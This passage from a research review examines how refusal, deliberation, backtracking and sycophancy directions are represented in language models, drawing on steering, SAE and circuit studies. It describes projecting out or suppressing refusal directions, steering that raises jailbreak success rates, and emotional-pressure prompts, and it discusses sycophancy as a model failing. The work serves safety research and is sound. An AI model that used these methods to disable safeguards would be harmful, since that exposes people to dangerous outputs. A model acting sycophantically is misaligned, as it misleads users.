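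Some of that mechanism may itself come indirectly from RLHF. Text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains its refusals, so a base model can learn to refuse by imitating a model that had preference training. Llama 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, didn't show the same reinforcement of an existing mechanism. However, in a later check reported in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older dataset called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests, so ChatGPT's output can't be the only source.

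Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, looked for the parts that chat training reuses. They trained SAEs on base models and found that these could also reconstruct the chat models' activations, with the unexplained variance rising by only 7–9 percentage points. They then took Gemma 2 2B and tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the features that responded most to harmful instructions:

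| How they chose the 64 features | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding the rebuilt direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the base model | 0.34 | under 5% |
| Activity in the chat model | 0.51 | about 50% |

Only five features were on both lists. Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training makes existing features respond to harmful instructions rather than creating new features for refusal, which they call "feature drift". The steering results support this, since a combination of base-model features can cause refusal in the chat model. But with a cosine of 0.51, that combination accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could involve base features outside the top 64, or something new that an SAE trained on the base model can't represent.

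Some base models can already refuse, and SFT can establish the direction that controls refusal in the finished model, so it is misleading to treat refusal simply as a product of RLHF. Preference training may then change when the model refuses. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare the shift from the SFT checkpoint to the preference-trained one with separate directions for harm and refusal, which none of these studies does.

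Even that comparison could miss the effect if it averaged the shift over all prompts. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the ORPO version of Llama gave fewer harmful answers than the SFT version, but it also refused fewer harmless prompts that looked dangerous (34.4% compared with 59.6%). If preference training moves harmful prompts two units towards refusal and an equal number of harmless ones two units away, the average shift along the refusal direction is zero. An RLHF direction built from that average could be perpendicular to the refusal direction even if training had made the model much better at deciding when to refuse.

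## Deliberation and the RLHF direction

"Deliberation" can mean three things in this research. A model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers. Within that chain, it can express uncertainty or backtrack, which means abandoning one approach for another. And when a request looks harmful, it can weigh whether to comply. Researchers have extracted directions for all three, but from different examples and at different points in the text:

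| Sense of deliberation | Examples compared | Where they read the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning for longer | Hard and easy maths problems | The token that opens the reasoning |
| Backtracking or expressing uncertainty | Passages that show the behaviour and reasoning in general | The passage and the token before it |
| Weighing whether to comply | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | The whole chain of thought, or the end of the prompt |

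An RLHF direction could overlap with one of these and be perpendicular to the others.

### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this length is set before the reasoning begins. They recorded the activation at the marker that opens the chain of thought and trained a probe to predict from it how many tokens of reasoning would follow. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 on MATH, a set of maths problems with five levels of difficulty.

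They computed a direction for each of the four harder levels by subtracting the average activation on the easiest problems from the average at that level. The four vectors had cosine similarities of around 0.99 at the best layer, and they grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning. Subtracting the same average from all four can raise the cosines, but the steady growth in length also suggests that harder problems lie further along a single line.

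Adding a small multiple of the average vector lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning without affecting the length of the final answer. This works partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. Shorter reasoning generally lowered accuracy. Moderate steering towards longer reasoning raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

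The direction may represent how difficult a problem is, with longer reasoning as a consequence. If so, preference training that moved a model along it might have made the model represent problems as harder than before, rather than teaching it to reason for longer about problems of a given difficulty.

*Learning to Ponder* (He and Tang, 2025) builds a "think longer" vector by contrasting prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking with prompts that ask for a direct answer. A small network then determines when to add this vector to the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. The vector reflects how the model represents an instruction rather than how hard the problem is, so it may not point in the same direction as the vector from MATH.

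Neither vector is a direction for good reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) used a synthetic task to look for directions that track whether reasoning is correct. Steering along them changed how much the model wrote and how often it backtracked, but didn't consistently improve its answers. Stronger steering often changed more outcomes, some for the better and some for the worse.

### Directions for backtracking and uncertainty

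Much of the work on specific reasoning behaviours uses models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and SFT. DeepSeek produced the distilled models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on text R1 had generated. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with five models that hadn't had this training. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for the others, and used a larger share of them to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples.

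Venhoff and colleagues then extracted vectors for these behaviours from three distilled models. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to scientific problems, and had GPT-4o label each passage by what the model was doing. For each behaviour *c*, they computed

$$u_c = \bar{a}_c - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}$$

where the first term is the average activation over passages with that label and the second is the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage to capture the point at which the model switches to the behaviour.

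To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the model's next-token predictions. If *L* measures that change and *a* is the activation, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx u_c \cdot \nabla_a L$$

The inner product here predicts a causal effect because one of the two vectors is a gradient, as described earlier. But it is only an approximation, and a change in predictions need not be a change in backtracking, so Venhoff and colleagues also steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. For backtracking, they used layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

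Most pairs of vectors had low cosine similarity, but the uncertainty and backtracking vectors had a moderate positive similarity. This makes sense, since models often express doubt before changing their approach. Some of the overlap may also come from how the vectors were extracted, because the token before a backtracking passage may be the last token of an uncertain one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude from their steering results that the two behaviours have fundamentally different mechanisms. Establishing this would require showing not only that each vector steers its own behaviour, but also that it has little effect on the other.

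Subtracting the overall average may also make the behaviours look more distinct than they are, because that average includes the behaviours themselves. If a dataset contained six equally common behaviours whose average activations were perpendicular and equally long, the subtraction would give every pair of vectors a cosine of −0.2 rather than 0. Using a shared neutral set raises cosines, as in the earlier example with sycophancy and refusal.

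Another problem is that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. Even when a label was correct, a model that backtracked once might continue with its original approach if restarted from the same point. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore builds its vectors only from points where the model repeats the behaviour with high probability.

### A backtracking direction from the base model

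Distillation makes models backtrack much more, possibly by using something the base model already represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They had the distilled model write 300 chains of thought, used GPT-4o to find where it backtracked, and ran the same text through both models. In each model, they took the average activation at tokens shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

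The most effective vectors came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They worked best at around layer 10 of 32, where the base model's and distilled model's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that comes before backtracking in this text, and distillation taught the model to respond to it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents a more abstract concept than backtracking, but they don't identify it.

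They measured backtracking by the proportion of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so they needed to rule out simpler explanations. They compared the base model's vector with five controls: the average activation, random noise, a copy of the current activation, and vectors for two other kinds of reasoning passage (deduction and setting up the problem). The base model's vector had a larger effect than any of them, though random noise also made the model write "wait" noticeably more often. The vector also did not directly raise the output scores of "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did, but were less effective for steering.

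Even so, this direction is only part of the mechanism. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, they found positive projections throughout the reasoning, including in many places where the model didn't backtrack. The model also backtracked in some places where the direction was absent. They suggest that the model combines several signals to decide when to backtrack, which would also explain why small pushes along the direction did little while moderate ones worked. They studied a single reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof.

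Refusal seems to have a weaker precursor in at least one base model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal directions from the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B and found a cosine of only 0.155. Unrelated directions would rarely exceed about half that. Noise can't explain the low value, since repeated estimates of each direction agreed at 0.99. But the comparison with backtracking is loose, because the models and training differ and the base model's direction may mostly represent harm, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

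### Why the link to RLHF is uncertain

DeepSeek turned Llama 3.1 8B into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about 800,000 samples from R1, without reinforcement learning, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). The model had no preference training of its own, so it can't have learned to backtrack directly from people's judgements about which response was better. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also produce reasoning behaviour without such judgements.

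*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses trained steering vectors to study what reinforcement learning adds to mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its response with particular words, such as "To" or "Step". Starting the response with such a word, without the vector, recovered much of the vector's benefit in Qwen and some of it in Llama. Vectors at middle layers often improved the models considerably, but their effects were harder to explain. As the change made by one of these vectors passed through the network, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't come from a single reasoning direction that runs through the whole model.

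The difference in average activations between a released reasoning model and its base model includes the effect of the training that taught it to reason. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream represents a friendly tone and the second represents deliberation. If preference training moves the average activation by (3, 0) and training on checkable tasks moves it by (0, 4), the total difference is (3, 4). Its cosine similarity with the deliberation direction, (0, 1), is 0.8. Someone who called this difference "the RLHF direction" would conclude that human preferences had taught the model to deliberate, even though preference training didn't move the average activation along the deliberation direction.

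Preference training could still affect deliberation in other models. If the preferred responses in a dataset show more careful working than the rejected ones, the preferred-minus-rejected vector should overlap with a deliberation direction. Distillation can also pass on the effects of preference training. The distilled models learned from text written by R1, which had gone through a further stage of reinforcement learning that included a safety reward model. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare a reasoning model just before and just after preference training, on the same chains of thought, and check whether it moved further along the deliberation directions than along unrelated ones.

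No published study appears to have measured the overlap between a deliberation direction and either an RLHF direction or the Assistant Axis. The closest causal result is the link between backtracking and the value axis in Qwen3-8B, but nobody has reported the cosine similarity between that axis and a backtracking vector.

Lu and colleagues compared the average activation for the default Assistant with vectors for 240 character traits. In Qwen 3 32B, "pensive" and "meticulous" were among the most similar traits, and "flippant" and "impulsive" were among the least similar. In Gemma 2 27B, "methodical" was near the top. The Assistant therefore resembles a thoughtful character, at least in how it writes, but a model can sound thoughtful without working through a problem first. Lu and colleagues say that none of the three models they studied had reasoning training, and they switched off Qwen's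 thinking mode. Their results therefore can't show whether the Assistant Axis overlaps with a direction for longer reasoning or backtracking.

### Where deliberation meets refusal

A chat model without written reasoning has to decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its response, but a reasoning model can decide while it writes its chain of thought. To test whether the chain affects the decision, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, then five final responses from each chain. If a model had decided before writing the chain, responses that follow the same chain should vary as much as responses that follow different chains. In all four models, responses that followed the same chain varied substantially less.

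For prompts where the choice of chain mattered most, the first few sentences largely settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and often the first sentence was enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the outcome on these prompts became clear more gradually.

These two models also learned to reason about safety in different ways. The distilled model has no documented safety training of its own. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with "deliberative alignment", which first teaches a model to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge model that scores safety. Of the kinds of deliberation, weighing whether to comply therefore has the most plausible link to preference training. The link is still indirect, because a judge applying a written policy may reward different responses from the ones people would prefer.

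Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal directions in these models by comparing activations for requests the models consistently refused with those for requests they consistently answered. They averaged the activations over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. Projecting out such a direction reduced refusals in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models without written reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%, so refusal was harder to separate from the models' general abilities. The direction distinguishes refusals from answers, whereas a direction for deliberation would have to distinguish requests the model considers at length from requests it settles immediately.

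The written reasoning can also sustain a refusal when the activations change. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B affected refusal much less when the model kept its original reasoning than when it wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning also produced part of the effect on its own, after the steering had stopped. They conclude that activations and written reasoning together maintain refusal, at least in this model.

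Deliberation complicates any test of whether an RLHF direction affects refusal. Steering along the direction could change the final response directly, or change the reasoning that leads to it. A researcher who keeps the original reasoning fixed measures only the first effect, while one who lets the model rewrite its reasoning measures both, so the two experiments could produce very different results for the same direction.

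Even the overlap between the harm and refusal directions depends on where in the text they are measured. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a standardised cosine of 0.98 between them at the end of the user's instruction, where they came from overlapping sets of examples. The cosine was 0.49 within the chain of thought, and 0.16 between harm at the instruction and refusal further on. In small tests with 7 and 10 requests, supplying reasoning for or against compliance could change the model's decision either way. The activations also shifted along the refusal direction, but comparable random directions showed shifts as large about one time in five. The changes in the model's decisions are therefore better evidence that the reasoning matters than the shifts in its activations are.

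The larger GPT-OSS-120B seems to have at least three directions involved in refusal. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports that steering along them has quite different effects:

| Direction | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How harmful the request seems before the model reasons about it | Changes behaviour smoothly, but impairs the model's abilities when strong |
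| Mismatch | Whether the written reasoning fits the prompt | Makes the model comply abruptly in one direction, and doubt itself and reason in loops in the other |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | Works unreliably and can leave the model deliberating without end |

Of the three directions, the refusal direction separated its examples best, but steering with it controlled refusal poorly. This is another case where a property is easy to read from the activations but hard to change by steering.

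The results also suggest that refusal and deliberation are causally linked, since steering along the refusal direction can prolong the reasoning. However, endless reasoning might partly be a reasoning model's reaction to any large disturbance. Ward and colleagues found that random noise makes a model write "wait" more often, which is consistent with this explanation. Steering with a random vector of the same size would be a useful control.

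*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* interprets the mismatch direction as linking the model's first impression of harm to its written reasoning and determining whether the reasoning can override that impression. If this is right, preference training could change how often a model refuses just by changing how readily its reasoning overrides its first impression. An RLHF direction built from that change might overlap with the mismatch direction but overlap little with the harmfulness and refusal directions.

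## How sycophancy and refusal directions relate to each other

Steering a model towards sycophancy tends to weaken refusal. This fits the idea that the sycophancy and refusal directions are opposed, since correcting a user and declining a request both risk displeasing them. If the directions are opposed, preference training that makes a model more sycophantic should also weaken its refusals, but training can change sycophancy a great deal without consistently changing how often the model refuses direct harmful requests.

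### Steering towards sycophancy

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. For each of nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness, they computed a difference-of-means vector from multiple-choice questions paired with answers that did or didn't show the behaviour. They derived candidate refusal directions from harmful and harmless instructions and chose the one that best controlled refusal.

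The sycophancy vectors consistently had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and steering towards sycophancy generally made models answer harmful requests more often. Steering along any of the nine vectors typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but often by much more with one.

To test whether overlap with refusal predicts these side effects, Li and colleagues measured how quickly the rate of harmful answers changed with steering strength:

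$$\text{slope}(v) = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the number in brackets is the multiple of *v* added to the activations. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts the slope from the vector's cosine with the refusal direction *r*:

$$\text{slope}(v) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, r) + \varepsilon$$

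The table gives R², the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine explains, for plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

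*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports its main result for jailbreak A, where the cosine explains at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. But steering changed Qwen 3B's results under that jailbreak by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was hardly any variation to explain. In the other two settings, the cosine predicted the side effects in Qwen 3B fairly well.

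The effect was also stronger in larger Qwen models. Under jailbreak A, a 0.1 drop in the cosine predicted an extra 12.5 percentage points of harmful answers per unit of steering in Qwen 7B and 19.3 in Qwen 32B.

However, each regression line is fitted to just nine vectors, only one of which is for sycophancy. The regression therefore shows that overlap with refusal predicts the side effects of steering in general, with no special role for sycophancy. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights had a positive cosine similarity with the refusal direction and made models refuse more, including on harmless requests. Li and colleagues conclude that these side effects depend on the vectors' geometry rather than on what the behaviours mean. But the usual refusal direction partly tracks harm, so a vector for hostile opinions may overlap with it because of what those opinions mean. Steering also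 changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 8.5 points in Llama and 12.3 in Qwen 7B, so broader disruption may explain some of the effect in those two models.

### Removing the refusal component

If the refusal component of a steering vector causes the side effects, removing it should reduce them. Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering. Across the models, this reduced the average change in the attack success rate by between 11% (Qwen 3B) and 25% (Llama), so at least three quarters of the effect remained.

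They offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as the work on concept cones suggests, so a vector perpendicular to one of them can still overlap with the others. Later layers may also convert the remaining vector into movement along the refusal direction, even though it had no component along that direction when it was added.

A cosine can explain over 85% of the variation in an effect even when removing the corresponding component removes less than a quarter of the effect. For example, suppose each vector overlaps three times as much with a second refusal-related direction as with the measured one, and both overlaps affect refusal equally per unit. The measured overlap then predicts the total effect perfectly, but removing it removes only a quarter of the effect. Noise could also contribute, because the reported average uses the absolute value of each change, so random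 changes in a few answers would count as an effect even if the vector did nothing.

The refusal component may still have a large effect for its size. If a vector has a cosine of −0.3 with refusal, removing its refusal component shortens it by less than 5%, so a 20% reduction in the side effect would be disproportionately large. This is good evidence that the overlap plays a causal role, though it leaves most of the side effect unexplained.

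### Suppressing refusal

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse effect in *SteeringSafety*. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then used a benchmark of 18 datasets to look for side effects on other behaviours. Suppressing refusal significantly increased sycophancy, along with attempts to befriend the user and prolong the conversation. Reasoning scores hardly changed.

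This fits the idea that sycophancy and refusal are opposed, but a negative cosine doesn't guarantee it. If *s* is the sycophancy direction, projecting refusal out of an activation *a* changes its projection onto *s* by

$$a'\cdot s - a\cdot s = -(a\cdot r)(r\cdot s)$$

With a cosine of −0.2 between the refusal direction *r* and the sycophancy direction *s*, removing *r* moves an activation with a refusal projection of 5 one unit towards sycophancy, and an activation with a projection of −5 one unit away from it. Questions that invite sycophancy are often harmless, so their refusal projections may well be low or negative. The increase in sycophancy could therefore depend more on how later layers respond to the missing refusal signal than on the angle between the directions.

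The sycophancy measurement is also rough. It uses 110 prompts to test whether the model will bend the truth to reinforce a user's existing views, and GPT-4o judges the responses. Siu and colleagues treat their results for this group of behaviours as indicative trends rather than precise measurements. They also limited responses to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to agree at first and then object.

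*SteeringSafety* can't show whether the relationship works both ways. Siu and colleagues didn't steer sycophancy, and they didn't try strengthening refusal because adding the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything. They hypothesize that side effects may arise from superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so moving along one feature's direction disturbs others.

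Some of the side effects come from steering the model on prompts that don't need it. Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts they wanted to affect. This suppressed refusal about as well as their strongest unrestricted steering, with smaller side effects. The apparent overlap between two behaviours can therefore depend partly on which prompts researchers apply the steering to.

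### Training sycophancy up or down

Steering is artificial, so it may not show what happens when training makes a model more or less sycophantic. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* with three Qwen3.5 base models. For each model, they collected pairs of sycophantic and independent responses to 1,400 prompts and selected the SAE feature whose activity differed most between the two kinds of response. Steering the 2B model along its feature's direction turned 87.7% of initially independent responses sycophantic.

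They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic responses and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. In some runs, they added the sycophancy direction to the activations throughout training and removed it afterwards. The resulting models were less sycophantic than those fine-tuned normally, because the added vector had already supplied part of the sycophancy needed to fit the training examples.

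Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model. Let *a* be the amount of sycophancy that the weights produce, *a*₀ its starting value, *t* the amount the examples call for and β the amount added from outside. Training minimises

$$w\,(a+\beta-t)^2+\rho\,(a-a_0)^2$$

where *w* is the pressure to fit the examples and ρ is the resistance to changing the weights. Compared with training without the added vector, the learned amount changes by

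$$a^*_\beta-a^*_0=-\frac{w}{w+\rho}\,\beta$$

Suppose the model starts at 0, the examples are best fit by 10, and *w* and ρ are equal. Ordinary training produces 5. If the researcher adds 4 along the direction during training, the weights learn only 3, and the model stays at 3 when the added vector is removed. Subtracting the direction during training makes the weights learn more than 5.

Wang and colleagues tested direct refusal on 296 harmful requests. In the 2B model, adding the direction during training lowered sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points and refusal by 7.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the 35B-A3B model, it lowered sycophancy by 53.5 points and raised refusal by only 1.7. Subtracting the direction raised sycophancy in all three models, while refusal fell modestly in the 2B model, stayed the same in the 9B model and rose slightly in the 35B-A3B model.

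This is evidence against a simple trade-off between sycophancy and refusal. The result is more striking because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of prompt used to find the feature, which should have made a link with refusal easier to detect. Random SAE directions sometimes raised refusal at least as much as the sycophancy direction did, so even the increases in refusal don't clearly come from reduced sycophancy.

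But adding the direction can lower refusal at one strength and raise it substantially at another. At twice the strength, the 2B model refused 75.7% of direct requests, compared with 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments show that sycophancy predicts direct refusal poorly, but that changing sycophancy can still affect how often a model refuses.

### Refusal under user pressure

The link is clearer when users press the model to comply. Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests with added emotional pressure. The table compares the base models, ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic responses, and fine-tuning with the sycophancy direction added at a strength chosen for each model.

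| Model | Training | Refusal of direct requests | Refusal under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | With added direction | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | With added direction | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B-A3B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
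| | With added direction | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic responses reduced refusal under pressure by about 25 points in the 9B model and 28 in the 35B-A3B model, roughly three times as much as it reduced direct refusal. Adding the direction during training prevented much of this loss. Both fine-tuned versions of the 35B-A3B model refused the same 235 direct requests. When pressure was added to those requests, 54 got a harmful answer only from the version trained without the direction, and none got one only from the version trained with it.

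So the original intuition may apply better to refusals that require resisting a user than to refusal in general, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal too, and Wang and colleagues don't compare against a model trained on independent responses. The test under pressure also doesn't use random directions as a control, so some of the recovery might come from disturbing the activations during training rather than from the sycophancy feature. The base models refused more often with pressure than without it, which suggests that the added wording may have made the requests look suspicious.

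### Why steering and training can give different answers

Steering applies the same change to every prompt. If the sycophancy and refusal directions have a negative cosine, steering towards sycophancy also lowers the refusal projection, whether the user wants praise for a poem or instructions for a crime. Later layers may amplify or counteract that change.

Training can instead teach the model a change that depends on the prompt. A model might become less willing to praise bad plans without changing how it processes harmful requests. A change that is the same for every prompt could also lie along a different direction from the original sycophancy direction, such as the sycophancy direction with its refusal component projected out. If this reproduces the responses in the training data equally well, the data doesn't favour the original direction. Different models could therefore learn different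 changes, with different effects on refusal.

The two studies also began with different directions. Li and colleagues extracted theirs from multiple-choice answers in chat models, while Wang and colleagues used single SAE features from base models and don't report the features' cosine with refusal. Those features may have had little geometric overlap with refusal to begin with. Earlier results showed that sycophantic agreement and praise can have quite different directions, so a negative cosine between one of them and refusal needn't hold for the other.

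Agreeing with a user is also different from doing what the user asks. The compliant persona that nearly eliminated refusal in Zhong and Li's Llama experiments shares information freely, but a model could adopt it without flattering users or becoming more likely to endorse a false belief.

### How much each direction explains

Even a precise cosine between the two directions would miss part of the relationship if the directions don't fully capture the behaviours. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by looking for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that carry out a particular computation. One kind produces the projection onto a behaviour direction, and another carries the effect of steering along that direction to the output.

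They measured how well a circuit *C* works by its faithfulness:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here *m* is the quantity being measured, such as the projection onto the refusal direction. The circuit should reproduce the clean run. In the corrupted run, the researchers have changed *m*. If *m* is 10 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 9 when only the circuit keeps its clean activations, the faithfulness is 90%. They counted a circuit as faithful at 85% or more.

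A small set of connections could account for refusal. After the refusal direction was projected out throughout the model, just 699 of 260,956 candidate connections were enough to rebuild 98.8% of the lost projection at layer 15. Disabling a separate set of 3,000 connections lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, and restoring only the refusal projection at layer 15 brought them back to 4.1, or 94% of the way.

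For sycophancy, by contrast, explaining the effect of steering took far fewer connections than explaining how the model normally produces its projection onto the sycophancy direction. A circuit of 2,998 connections carried almost the whole effect of steering along this direction, which was taken from the model's responses. Steering lowered a judge's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and to 39.4 when its effect could pass only through that circuit. The largest circuit tested for the normal projection had 14,656 connections and was only 77% faithful.

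Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then ran the model on the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be. At layer 20, they replaced the component of the sycophantic run's activation along the direction *v* with the corresponding component from the other run:

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{syc}} + v\left[v\cdot(h_{\text{non}}-h_{\text{syc}})\right]$$

Replacing only the activation's component along the usual direction removed 29.7% of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. These percentages come from separate interventions, so the first two need not sum to the third, but they show that much of the sycophancy produced by the instructions depends on activity perpendicular to the usual direction. Previous work described by Aamir and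 Bin Adil also found that steering sycophancy worked only through a few attention heads in the middle layers, and not along probe directions in the residual stream.

A cosine between this sycophancy direction and refusal therefore doesn't show whether the perpendicular part of sycophancy reinforces refusal, opposes it or has no effect on it. The 94% for refusal and the 30% for sycophancy aren't directly comparable, because the refusal test restores something that a targeted intervention had removed, while the sycophancy test compares the effects of two natural instructions. Refusal might look less compact in a test like the one for sycophancy. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't report whether the refusal and sycophancy circuits share connections.

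### Looking for shared features

A small analysis posted on a forum compared the features behind refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on the base model, at layers 7 to 25. At each layer, the analyst selected features aligned with the refusal or sycophancy direction, then estimated how much each contributed to the model's output. The strongest refusal features peaked around layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy features around layer 18. No feature ranked in the top 5, 10 or 20 for both behaviours at any layer.

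This is evidence against the two behaviours depending on the same few features at the same layer, but the test could easily have missed other kinds of overlap. Each layer has its own SAE, so the test can't match a refusal feature at layer 11 to a sycophancy feature at layer 18, even if both represent the same idea. At most layers, only a few features passed the analyst's threshold for either behaviour. The selection step also excluded any feature that affected both behaviours but was not closely aligned with their directions.

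The sycophancy measure was narrow too. The analyst compared ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions claiming that three other AIs had chosen a wrong answer. The direction may partly represent the extra sentence, and the strongest sycophancy feature also responded to logic and mathematical notation. The difference in depth is still a reason for caution about a cosine similarity from one layer, since that layer may suit one behaviour much better than the other.

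### What is shared

The best-supported overlap is causal. Steering towards sycophancy weakens refusal in several model families, and suppressing refusal increases at least one kind of sycophancy. The directions also overlap geometrically, since the sycophancy vectors from multiple-choice questions point partly away from refusal. However, removing the refusal component from steering vectors leaves most of their effect on harmful answers. The forum analysis found no overlap between individual features. None of these studies measures statistical entanglement, meaning whether projections onto the two directions vary together across ordinary prompts.

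The training results suggest that sycophancy and refusal have more in common when a user presses for a particular response. Recognising a harmful request and resisting pressure to answer it may depend on different parts of the model, and sycophancy seems more likely to interfere with resisting pressure.

So an overlap between the RLHF and sycophancy directions isn't enough to infer that preference training changes refusal. Suppose an RLHF direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the sycophancy direction, and the sycophancy direction has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction. The cosine between the RLHF and refusal directions could be anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.75. Researchers have to measure it directly, and test refusal with and without user pressure.

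## Interpreting one direction when several are correlated

An RLHF direction that overlaps with the sycophancy direction may also overlap with the refusal direction, and those two may overlap with each other. When they do, it is hard to tell from any one cosine similarity what the RLHF direction represents.

### A worked example

Take three directions with these invented cosines:

| Pair | Cosine |
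|---|---|
| RLHF and sycophancy | 0.5 |
| RLHF and refusal | 0.6 |
| Sycophancy and refusal | 0.3 |

In three coordinates, the RLHF direction is *g* = (1, 0, 0), the sycophancy direction is *s* = (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the refusal direction is *r* = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

The cosine of 0.3 suggests that sycophancy and refusal are somewhat related. To see whether they have anything in common apart from their overlap with the RLHF direction, project *g* out of both. This leaves *s*′ = *s* − 0.5*g* and *r*′ = *r* − 0.6*g*, and their inner product is

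$$s'\cdot r' = s\cdot r-(s\cdot g)(r\cdot g)=0.3-0.5\times 0.6=0$$

The whole overlap between sycophancy and refusal lay along the RLHF direction.

Projecting out a direction can also create an overlap. If *s* and *r* had been perpendicular, the same calculation would give a dot product of −0.3 between the remainders, or a cosine of −0.43 after scaling both to length one. Someone who looked only at the remainders would conclude that sycophancy and refusal were opposed. Neither cosine is the "true" relationship, since the original measures the overlap between the full directions and the one after projection measures the overlap between their remainders.

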